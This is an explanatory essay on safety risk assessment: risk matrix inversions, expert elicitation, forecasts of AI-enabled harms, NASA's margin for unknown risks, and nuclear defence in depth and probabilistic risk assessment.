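Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to advanced AI and identified human, organisational and feedback-related causes of harm that an earlier outline of a safety argument had not made explicit. That outline was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list prompts to help analysts look for causes specific to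 AI. They developed the list for a simple arrangement with one controller and have not yet fully dealt with groups of AI agents or systems that alter their own training, where even the control structure is hard to draw.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

The most common tool for ranking hazards is the risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) reproduces the matrix from MIL-STD-882E, an American military safety standard.

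| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The team places each hazard in a cell of the matrix and deals with the High ones first. This doesn't strictly require data, since people can usually agree on whether something is "remote". But each category covers a wide range, so the matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose, with invented boundaries, that "remote" means a yearly chance between one in a million and one in 1,000, that "critical" means a loss of $1 million to $10 million, and that "catastrophic" means anything larger. A hazard with a chance of two in a million and a loss of $20 million is rated Serious,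 and its expected cost is $40 a year. Another, with a chance of nine in 10,000 and a loss of $9 million, is rated only Medium, although its expected cost is $8,100 a year, about 200 times as much. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion.

In 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can systematically misrank hazards. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show this. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as low. Hazards that are low on both scales are rated Low, those high on both are rated High, and the rest are Medium. Suppose that each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75, so that more severe hazards are less likely.

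| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk (product) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Hazard A has the largest risk and the lowest rating. The same reversal happens everywhere on this line. A Low hazard has a probability and severity both between 0.25 and 0.5, so its risk is always above 0.125, while a Medium hazard's risk is never more than 0.125. Whenever the matrix gives two hazards different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking them at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, notes that ranking errors are possible even when probability and severity are unrelated.

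Real hazards do not fall exactly on a line, but serious accidents are usually rarer than minor ones, so the relationship that causes the trouble is common. A matrix is most reliable for comparing hazards when one is clearly worse on both scales, though few people need a matrix in those cases.

The arithmetic also depends on the likelihood ratings being correct. Leveson describes the official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, in which assessors rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable because the hardware was duplicated and the software was rigorously developed. Neither precaution corrects a wrong requirement. An STPA study of the same helicopter found realistic ways for every failure dismissed as improbable to happen.

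Leveson proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls. Causes that designers can eliminate rank best, followed by causes that design can make less common, causes that somebody can detect and mitigate, and finally causes for which the only defence is training and procedures. Engineers can judge this early in a project, before anyone could estimate a failure rate, and can use it to find where better design would help. As a ranking of risk, however, it would rate a danger that arises once a century and depends on training as worse than one that arises every day and depends on an alarm. The categories are still ordered labels, so they can produce inversions like those in the older matrix.

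### Asking experts for numbers

Finer categories would remove some inversions, but someone would have to estimate the frequencies used to assign hazards to them. Without failure data, those estimates can only come from the judgement of people who understand the system. Formal expert elicitation collects that judgement in a form others can examine.

The organisers choose experts with different backgrounds and, ideally, known disagreements. They divide the question into parts that an expert can reason about, such as how often a pump starts late and what happens if it does. For each quantity, they ask for a range before a best guess, because experts who start with a single figure tend to stay too close to it. The expert sets the range so that they see a 5 per cent chance of the true value lying below it and a 5 per cent chance of it lying above.

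To test experts' calibration, the organisers include questions to which they know the answers and the experts do not. About nine in ten of the true answers should fall inside an expert's 90 per cent ranges, so an expert should miss about two out of 20. An expert who misses eight of the 20 is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would do that badly only about once in 2,400 tests. Thomas reports that experts are usually overconfident and that they differ greatly from one another. Some organisers give more weight to the experts who did well on the test questions, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed.

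The method of combining experts' estimates can affect the result as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of an accident at one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The ordinary average is about one in 2,700, and nearly all of it comes from the most pessimistic estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is one in 10,000. Neither is the correct answer, and the organisers should publish all three estimates alongside the average they choose.

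Earthquakes at nuclear sites are the established example of assessing a hazard with little data. Strong earthquakes in the eastern United States are so rare that there are few instrument records for calculating how hard the ground might shake. In the late 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute each used panels of experts to assess the hazard at the same nuclear plants, and their results differed markedly. One expert's model of ground shaking accounted for much of Livermore's average estimate. The American nuclear regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to find out what had gone wrong. The committee reported in 1997 that much of the problem came from how the studies had handled their experts.

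The committee's procedure separates roles that the earlier studies had mixed. Some experts act as proponents and argue for a particular earthquake model, while others supply data. Evaluators have to set aside their own favourites and weigh all the models against the evidence. They arrange the models as weighted branches of a tree, which a computer uses to calculate a range of hazard estimates. The evaluators then revisit the judgements that affect the result most. A separate panel reviews the process while there is still time to correct it. The committee defined four levels of effort, from a small team reading the literature to a series of workshops that can take years.

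This procedure relies on argument and review and does not score experts against known answers. It aims to represent the full range of views that informed specialists could defend, which makes the result reproducible and open to challenge. The truth may still lie outside that range if all the specialists share a mistake.

### Estimates of AI risk

Most of the figures that AI developers publish measure what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores are inputs to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. A high score on a hacking test does not show how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do. Touzet and colleagues want developers to map each step from hazard to harm and estimate its likelihood and severity, using calibrated experts where there are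 no data. They also want the estimates to reflect how one step affects the next, since treating the steps as independent would repeat the mistake that PRA analysts make with linked safety valves.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 forecasters with strong records, to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if the models also had stronger safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

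A median does not show how far people disagree. In a forecasting tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38 per cent. The question covered every way AI could cause extinction, including misuse. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

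Carpenter and colleagues suggest dividing the work between two teams. One writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and the other, a team of insurance underwriters, estimates the probability and cost of each. The teams stay independent and repeat the exercise so that the list of imagined events grows. Carpenter and colleagues expect the underwriters to curb both excessive pessimism and complacency. They support the scheme with a mathematical model, but have not yet shown that underwriters can price events for which they have no claims history.

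### Whether a rough number helps

Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions, because decision-makers have to weigh risks against each other and against cost. On this view, even a wrong rough number is useful, because whoever produces it has to state assumptions that critics can challenge individually. Critics have much less to challenge when a manager calls a hazard "unlikely".

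Leveson and Thomas think that estimating a probability for such hazards does more harm than good. Leveson objects to analysts who make up probabilities for software and human behaviour "out of thin air", and reports that probabilistic risk assessment has done poorly in each of the few scientific evaluations of it. A figure looks like a measurement, and senior people in an organisation may never see the guesses behind it. Mylius likewise argues that qualitative judgement may suit advanced AI better, since data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.

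The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 gives each side some support. Engineers originally classified the two O-rings sealing a joint in the booster rocket as redundant, meaning that the backup would hold if the first ring failed. Thomas cites this as a false assumption of independence, since cold and mechanical pressure affected both rings. But the classification was explicit, and NASA staff proposed changing it. The rocket's manufacturer disagreed, but the official status eventually changed. The assumption was therefore exposed and corrected before the accident, as defenders of explicit estimates would hope, but the shuttle still flew.

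The Black Hawk assessment suggests that words, like numbers, can carry false authority. The rating "improbable" in its matrix closed off further inquiry as effectively as a decimal could have. An organisation that bans rough probabilities will probably keep using such words, which are harder to check than the probabilities.

Whether anyone can correct an estimate depends on what it describes. In the biosecurity study, most participants expected AI models to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but a model had reached it by 2025. Because the forecast was explicit, the error was obvious within months, and anyone using the study could move from the 0.3 per cent estimate to the 1.5 per cent one. The estimates of epidemics would take far longer to check. By the rule of three, supporting a yearly chance below 0.3 per cent would take 1,000 years without such an epidemic, and supporting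 one below 1.5 per cent would take 200, and both estimates would be out of date long before then.

Explicit numbers are therefore most justified for the intermediate steps of a scenario, where evidence can arrive in time to change a decision, and least justified for the total, which also needs a separate allowance for scenarios that nobody listed. A total can still be useful for comparing options, such as the biosecurity study's estimates with and without safeguards, because some of the errors affect both estimates. Using a total to show that a system falls below a fixed limit is much harder to justify. If the experts' estimates lie on both sides of the limit, averaging them does not settle their disagreement, and the decision-maker needs some other rule for choosing.

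## Allowing a margin for accidents nobody foresaw

Analysts can see how far past calculations fell short by looking at the records of older systems, although Hansson doubted that a calculation could correct for its own mistakes. NASA has turned such comparisons into a rule. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett present the data behind it in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, and NASA (2014) included the method in its *System Safety Handbook*.

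### Dividing the limit by K

Benjamin and colleagues divide a system's actual risk into two parts. Known risks are those that a probabilistic risk assessment lists and estimates properly. The rest are "unknown and underappreciated" risks, which are accidents that nobody thought of or that were given too low a probability. Both space shuttle losses came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew that cold could make Challenger's O-rings fail, and that foam from the external tank could damage an orbiter, as it did to Columbia in 2003. They underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had succeeded and because nobody had checked the models of foam damage across the full range of flight conditions.

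Let K be the total risk before the first flight divided by the known risk. The total is then K times the known risk, and it must not exceed the safety threshold, which is the highest total risk the agency will tolerate when the system enters service. Dividing both sides by K gives the rule:

calculated known risk ≤ threshold ÷ K

Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 150 chance of losing the crew on each flight, and K is 5. The known risks may then total at most 1 in 750. The remaining 4 in 750 is the margin for everything the analysis missed. A spacecraft with a calculated risk of 1 in 400 fails under this rule because its implied total risk is 1 in 80, although it would pass if NASA compared the calculated risk directly with the threshold.

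Engineers already keep reserves of this sort for weight and money because estimates can be too low. The shuttle programme, for example, cost 4.6 times its original estimate after adjusting for inflation. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the optimism and tight schedules behind such overruns also lead people to underestimate risk.

### How far past estimates fell short

The shuttle has the best-documented history. Benjamin and colleagues list these estimates of the chance of losing the crew on one flight:

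| Date | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | PRA of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar, unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA's risk estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000, according to its director of shuttle operations in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

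In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the probabilistic risk assessment that NASA had built after the loss of Columbia, which drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at important points in the shuttle's history. The risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. To estimate what a careful analyst could have known at the time, Benjamin and colleagues then replaced the figures for debris strikes and booster failure with the much lower ones for the improved shuttle. This gave a known risk of 1 in 42 for the first flight, so K, the ratio of the first risk to the second, was about 3.5. K was about 5 before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, and about 3 before the 87th.

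The shuttle's early successes were weak evidence against a risk as high as 1 in 12 per flight. At that rate, the shuttle would still have had about one chance in eight of completing 24 flights without a loss.

Rockets fail more often when their designs are new. Benjamin and colleagues counted failures in 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of the systems flew at least five times, and 21 of their 75 first-five flights failed, or 28 per cent. The failure rate over all 3,665 launches by the 19 systems was about 7 per cent, a quarter of the early rate. But rockets that flew often dominate the overall figure, and one Russian family accounts for 43 per cent of the launches. If each of the 15 systems counts equally, the overall rate is about 12 per cent, and the early rate is only a little over twice as high.

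The 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted that an American nuclear reactor would have one core-melt accident in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one in about 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the excess to misleading instruments at Three Mile Island and to dangerous actions by the operators at Chernobyl, of a kind that analysts did not then model. They treat Fukushima as a known risk, but concede that others would call it underappreciated.

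Three accidents are too few to measure K well. If the prediction had been right for every reactor, there would have been about a 4 per cent chance of three or more accidents in that time. The study probably underestimated the worldwide rate, but the true ratio could be well above or below four. The comparison also applies a prediction for American reactors to the whole world, including Chernobyl's very different Soviet design.

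### Choosing K for a new system

NASA's handbook suggests values of K based on this history. In the table below, "new technology" also covers familiar technology combined in new ways, designs scaled beyond past experience, and parts so closely linked that problems spread quickly. The last column applies each value to the 1 in 150 threshold.

| K | Circumstances | Main precedent | Limit on known risk |
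|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights | 1 in 150 |
| 2 | Little time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new technology | Delta rocket | 1 in 300 |
| 3 | Moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical management; new technology | Atlas rocket | 1 in 450 |
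| 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and inclusive management | Shuttle, if the changes made after Columbia had been in place from the start | 1 in 450 |
| 5 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical management; new technology | Shuttle as it flew | 1 in 750 |
| 10 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management; technology well beyond experience | Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets | 1 in 1,500 |

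Each condition has a plausible reason behind it. In a complex system, a failure can spread between subsystems that share pipes or power. Tests of individual subsystems seldom reveal this, and testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions costs too much to do often. New technology contains faults that nobody has had time to find. Delta avoided many of them because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Schedule pressure leads to mistakes, and one standard method for estimating human error multiplies the error rate by five when people are constantly short of time. In a hierarchical organisation, warnings may not reach the people who could act on them. Dividing work among suppliers adds to the danger if nobody oversees how the parts fit together. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one organisation's software used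 metric units and another supplied data in imperial units.

The values are less well supported than the reasons for them. Most rows depend on a single programme, and the conditions tended to occur together, so nobody can separate the effect of haste on the Soviet figure from the effects of management or new technology. Benjamin and colleagues found almost no unknown risk in Delta's early record, which would put its K near 1, yet they use Delta to justify a value of 2. NASA describes its worked example as an illustration of a way of thinking and does not argue for particular values.

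The table also creates an awkward incentive. A developer that persuades NASA it has inclusive management and puts safety first can move from K = 5 to K = 3, which raises the permitted known risk from 1 in 750 to 1 in 450 without any change to the spacecraft. This is reasonable if the organisation really has changed, but management style is harder to verify than hardware.

### Why the margin is a ratio

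NASA accounts for unknown risks with a ratio rather than a fixed amount because measures against a known danger often protect against others. After the Columbia accident, for example, crews began inspecting the shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the same inspections could reveal damage from micrometeoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that this reasoning fails when a repair addresses only one accident.

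Ignoring this exception can let a spacecraft pass the test when its total risk is above the threshold. Suppose a spacecraft has a known risk of 1 in 500 and an unknown risk four times as large. Its designers duplicate one valve, which lowers the known risk to 1 in 750 and satisfies the rule for a threshold of 1 in 150. But the second valve does not reduce the unknown risk, which is still 4 in 500, so the true total is about 1 in 107.

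### What experience does to the margin

For the shuttle and the three rocket families that Benjamin and colleagues plotted, total risk fell in proportion to e^(−0.018N), where N is the number of flights. It halved after about 40 flights and reached roughly a tenth of its original level after 125. They attribute the similar rates to a policy, shared by all the programmes, of changing the vehicle's design or operation to remove each cause that a failure exposed.

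Flying does not reduce risk unless somebody finds and fixes the causes. The smooth curve implies that the shuttle's risk should have fallen by about a third over its first 24 flights. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. Her estimates of the risk changed in steps. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. A new way of applying foam, adopted to avoid Freon, then raised it by about 80 per cent, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 per cent.

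A developer should therefore reduce K only for faults it has found and corrected, and only for the version that flew. Guarro (2014) notes in *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements* that the 39 flights of the American Titan IV involved two substantially different main rockets and three arrangements of upper stage. The early flights that reveal the faults are also the most dangerous, which is one reason to introduce a new system in stages.

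NASA's limits become stricter as experience accumulates. In one of its examples, the threshold is 1 in 100 and K is 5, so the known risk may be as high as 1 in 500 at first. By the time the system is mature, the known risk must be no higher than 1 in 1,000. K should be close to 1 by then, so that is also the limit on the total risk. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, add that meeting the limit is not enough if the developer could reasonably make the system safer.

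### How much depends on judgement

The choice of comparison systems can change the estimated failure rate severalfold. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018) counted only American rockets launched since 1980 by developers that already had at least five successes. It included major modifications of existing rockets as well as new designs. Of 151 first and second flights, 15 failed, or about 10 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in the older worldwide data. A company with a long record would naturally prefer the newer figure, but a company building its first rocket cannot fairly use it, because the sample excluded developers with fewer than five successes.

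The shuttle's K also depends on a judgement made with hindsight. Nobody knows what probability a thorough analyst would have assigned to booster failure in 1981, and using the figure for the redesigned booster assumes the analyst would have seen very little danger. The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 was higher than the reconstructed known risk of 1 in 42. Measured against the 1983 estimate, K for the first flight would be about 3.

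Even a well-chosen K provides less protection than most engineering margins. NASA sets weight reserves to give high confidence that a spacecraft will stay within its limit, and cost and schedule reserves to give 70 per cent confidence. K is only a best estimate, because NASA thinks a high-confidence figure would be too hard to justify. A system that only just satisfies the rule may therefore have roughly an even chance of exceeding the threshold. If a designer assumes that K is 5 but it is actually 10, a known risk of 1 in 750 means a total risk of 1 in 75, twice what the threshold allows.

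### When there is no full analysis to multiply

Benjamin and colleagues' table applies only if a full PRA has already covered the known risks and its result is consistent with experience of similar systems. The 1982 shuttle estimate shows why this condition is needed. Multiplying even its most pessimistic figure, 1 in 1,000, by 5 gives 1 in 200, still far below the retrospective estimate of 1 in 12. To reach that figure, the multiplier K would have had to be at least 83.

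Titan IV had the same problem. Its published design reliability implied one failure in 400 flights for the rocket without its upper stage, but it failed twice in 39, about 20 times as often. Guarro explains that such figures are based on random breakdowns of parts and exclude mistakes in design and manufacture. In the American launches he reviewed, from 1957 to early 2011, random breakdowns caused none of the failures with a known cause.

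Where the analysis is incomplete but similar systems have a record, the record is a better starting point. Cross and Vesely begin with the failure rates of engines, electronics and other major parts on first and second flights. For an imaginary rocket with seven engines and motors, these add up to a failure probability of 13 per cent on its first flight. Allowing for parts already proven on other rockets reduces it to 9 per cent. They then combine the historical figure with a PRA estimate:

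p = (1 − f) × PRA estimate + f × historical estimate

Here f is the share of early risk that remains after engineers have taken credit for proven parts and thorough checking. If the PRA gives 1 in 500, history gives 1 in 10, and f is 0.12, the combined estimate is about 1 in 73, and most of it comes from history. The assessor has to justify f, and Cross and Vesely warn that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

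Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, define the completeness of an analysis as known risk divided by total risk, the inverse of K. They treat completeness as uncertain, so they use a range of values for it. Their method also needs a separate belief about total risk, based on familiarity with similar systems. For example, launch failure rates have never fallen much below 1 in 200, so an analyst should doubt any claim that a new rocket will do better than 1 in 500. They criticise ordinary PRAs for giving decision-makers false reassurance, because the uncertainty ranges reflect only doubts about the listed events.

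A developer with neither a full analysis nor comparable systems has no basis for choosing K or for borrowing the shuttle's value of 5. The developer can still treat whatever risk it can calculate as a minimum and reject a design if that minimum is too high. The total risk may be too high even when the minimum is acceptable, so approval has to depend on protections that would work even if the analysis had missed something.

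## Layers of protection in nuclear power

Regulators had to approve nuclear reactors before anyone could calculate the chance of a reactor accident, so they required protections that did not depend on the calculation. American regulators have since added probabilistic risk assessment to those protections, and they still argue about how much weight to give each.

### Licensing by postulated accident

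The American rules of the 1960s and 1970s centred on design-basis accidents, those that a plant must be able to withstand. Cunningham explains in *Considerations of Uncertainty in Regulatory Decision Making* that regulators chose these accidents to cover the conditions that any credible event would produce. A typical design-basis accident is the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The designer must show by calculation that temperatures, pressures and radioactive releases would stay within fixed limits after such a break.

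These calculations are deliberately pessimistic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives the example of a battery. Under the older approach, an engineer treats the battery as flat once it reaches a set limit, although it would probably last longer. A probabilistic analyst instead estimates the chance that the battery is flat at each of several points. The fixed limit gives a clear pass or fail, but it does not show how likely the battery is to run out.

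Under the single-failure rule, the designer also assumes that one component of the safety systems fails when the plant needs it. If one pump is enough to cool the reactor, the plant must have two. Applying this rule does not require failure rates, so regulators could use it from the start. But two pumps that each fail once in ten demands satisfy the rule just as well as two that each fail once in 10,000, and the rule does not deal with a fault that stops both pumps.

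Defence in depth means having several protective layers, arranged so that no single failure or analytical mistake leads to disaster. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter and attached paper from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the history of the idea. In 1967 an official of the NRC's predecessor described three lines of defence: sound design and operation to prevent accidents, safety systems to stop mishaps from growing, and further systems to confine radioactive material. By 1994 an NRC document listed five: prevention, safety systems, containment, accident management, and siting and emergency plans. Some engineers use the term more narrowly for the physical barriers around the fuel, which are its metal cladding, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building.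 In either sense, designers arrive at the layers by asking what would happen if each one failed.

### What the Reactor Safety Study added

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the NRC's first PRA. It examined two reactors built to the existing rules, covered more accidents than those in the design-basis set, and estimated how often each would happen and how many people it would harm. Cunningham points out that the study in effect measured how well the layers and safety margins worked.

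PRA also exposed accidents that designers had missed by considering one system at a time. ACRS gives the example of a leak where two systems meet. Valves separate the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit from weaker pipes, some of which run outside the containment building. If the valves fail, reactor water can burst the weaker pipes and escape, so the same fault can both drain the reactor and bypass the containment.

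Interest in PRA grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and in the late 1980s every operating American plant used it to look for weaknesses. In 1995 the NRC told its staff to use PRA as widely as the methods and data allowed, both to remove unnecessary conservatism and to support new requirements, while keeping defence in depth. The NRC calls decisions made this way "risk-informed", to distinguish them from "risk-based" decisions, which would follow the calculated number alone.

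Regulatory Guide 1.174, published in 1998, applies this policy to operators who want to change the terms on which a plant holds its licence. It has five principles:

1. The change complies with the regulations, or the operator openly asks for an exemption.
2. The plant keeps its defence in depth.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
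5. The operator monitors the results.

Only the fourth principle requires a risk figure. An optional set of fire rules applies the principles together. Operators who adopt these rules can make some changes without asking the NRC first if the yearly chance of core damage rises by less than one in 10 million and the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactive material rises by less than one in 100 million. They must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins.

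### Working through what the analysis leaves out

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides epistemic uncertainty into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often large earthquakes occur. Model uncertainty concerns how things behave. For example, two standard computer programs still give different predictions of how molten fuel moves through a reactor. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model omits.

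The procedure has seven stages, labelled A to G. Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators, and its operator wants to take one out of service for 14 days a year instead of 3. The change must not increase the yearly chance of core damage by more than one in a million. This limit and all other figures in the example are invented.

In stage A, the operator confirms that the decision depends on comparing a PRA result with an NRC guideline. In stage B, the operator works out what the PRA has to cover. The plant relies on the generators when it loses grid power, so the PRA should include everything that could cut that power. This PRA includes grid failures but omits high winds.

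In Stage C, the operator tests whether the omission matters. Sometimes a qualitative argument is enough, as when the operator dismisses river flooding because the plant is on a hill. Otherwise the operator can do a bounding analysis, which uses assumptions so pessimistic that the true risk should be no higher than the estimate. Suppose that winds cut the grid supply once in 100 years, that the remaining generator fails on one demand in 20, and that losing all power always damages the core. The extra 11 days are 3 per cent of a year, so the added risk is 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.05, or 15 in a million a year. This is 15 times the limit, so the operator cannot ignore the wind. If such winds came only once in 10,000 years, the added risk would be 0.15 in a million a year, and the operator could probably ignore them.

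Suppose a nuclear plant has two generators of the same model, and the failure probability for that model is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 9 in 100. The average is 5 in 100, and squaring it gives a 25 in 10,000 chance that both generators fail. This is too low because the two generators share the same failure probability, whichever it is. Even if they fail independently once that probability is known, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 81 in 10,000 in the second, which averages 41 in 10,000.

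In stage E, the operator runs sensitivity studies, repeating the calculation with other plausible assumptions. For example, the plant's batteries might last four hours or eight. If the result stays below the limit either way, the uncertainty does not affect the decision, but if four hours would push it over the limit, the operator has to address the uncertainty.

In stage F, the operator decides what to do about such problems. It can narrow the request, for example by doing repairs only in calm seasons, or improve the PRA by modelling high winds realistically. It can also compensate by bringing in a spare generator, or promise to monitor the equipment. If the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling a significant omitted hazard, it expects a model that meets the standard. If no standard exists, the operator can submit the bounding analysis. NRC staff review the whole argument in stage G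 and can reject it.

A bounding analysis works only for hazards that somebody has listed. In 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the reactor's pressure over about 16 square inches. Engineers knew that boric acid corrodes steel, but they had underestimated how fast because they made wrong assumptions about such leaks. The NRC later calculated that the damage had added a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over one year. For gaps like this, Drouin and colleagues recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

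The frequency of some identified hazards is so uncertain that an average means little. For these, the NRC course suggests looking at the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the core is damaged if the hazard occurs. An analyst can estimate this without knowing how often the hazard occurs, and use it to find where the plant's layers of protection are weakest.

### Electrical arcing faults

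A high-energy arcing fault is a powerful electrical discharge through air that can blow open equipment and start a fire. Weerakkody's *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault* describes how the NRC dealt with new evidence about these faults. A 2013 international review listed 48 of them, about a tenth of the fires in its database. Later tests suggested that the existing PRA method might give inaccurate estimates of how far the damage spreads.

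The NRC handled the question under LIC-504, a procedure it wrote after Davis-Besse, when congressional auditors recommended a clear process for deciding when to shut down a plant. Staff assessed two plants using both the old method and an updated one. The table gives the estimated number of core-damage accidents per million years of operation. Switchgear is equipment that switches and protects circuits, and bus ducts are enclosures for heavy conductors.

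| Plant | Source of the fault | Old method | Updated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switchgear | 13 | 1.7 |
| 1 | Bus ducts | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Total | 14 | 2.2 |
| 2 | Switchgear | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Bus ducts | 0.14 | 33 |
| 2 | Total | 0.51 | 34 |

At Plant 1 the estimate fell by more than four-fifths, because the updated method accounts for fire barriers around cables and the plant cuts off electrical faults quickly. At Plant 2 it rose almost 70-fold, mainly because the updated method assumes that damage around bus ducts reaches more cables. Some of the difference between the plants arises because the model of Plant 2 was simpler and more pessimistic.

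The old method always assumed that damage reached further above the switchgear than the updated method does, but it left out an area just above and in front of the cabinet. The extra caution overhead did not protect cables in that area.

Staff also roughly estimated how often serious arcing faults would lead to core damage at American plants in general. They counted six such faults in about 1,200 reactor-years, or 5 per 1,000 reactor-years. They multiplied this rate by 1 in 1,000, a high estimate of the chance that such a fault leads to core damage, and got 5 per million reactor-years. Weerakkody calls this small compared with the NRC's safety goals, but not negligible.

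That estimate is a weaker upper bound than it appears. It is based on only six events, so the true rate of faults could easily be twice as high. The estimate is also an average, and the updated figure for Plant 2 is nearly seven times larger. Some of the danger comes from events after the fault, which Weerakkody concedes are hard to capture in a PRA. At the Maanshan plant in Taiwan in 2001, a fault disabled one emergency power supply and cut the grid connection to the other. The remaining diesel generator then failed for an unrelated reason, and smoke delayed repairs. The reactor unit had no alternating-current power for about two hours.

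The NRC chose to notify operators of the risk and the updated method and to brief its inspectors, rather than impose new requirements. The case for concentrating on maintenance was good, because an industry study had judged 64 per cent of these faults preventable and a few scenarios accounted for much of the risk at both plants. The decision is easier to defend for an average plant than for one like Plant 2, whose operator might not discover the problem unless it chose to use the updated method.

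### A principle or a remedy for ignorance

In its 1999 letter, the ACRS asked whether defence in depth is a principle in its own right or a way to compensate for uncertainty. The committee complained that regulators had made "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" to resist changes that risk analysis supported. Its examples included new leakage limits for steam generator tubes and requirements for software-based controls.

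The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) calls those who treat defense in depth as a principle "structuralists". They would require a containment building and emergency plans however unlikely an accident seemed. "Rationalists" would first calculate the risk as well as they could, then add protection in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. They want a reason for each measure and a point at which there is enough protection. In its letter, the ACRS accepts that, on the rationalist view, a reactor might conceivably meet its limit on large releases without a containment building.

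ACRS illustrated the rationalist approach with a reactor that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year and a containment that would fail in half of such accidents. Earlier studies suggested that this would generally meet the NRC's goal for early deaths among people living nearby. The committee also wanted to limit how uncertain the estimated frequency of a large release could be. Two designs might have the same average estimate, but one could be reliable to within a factor of three and the other only to within a factor of 100. The second design might need a stronger containment or a lower average.

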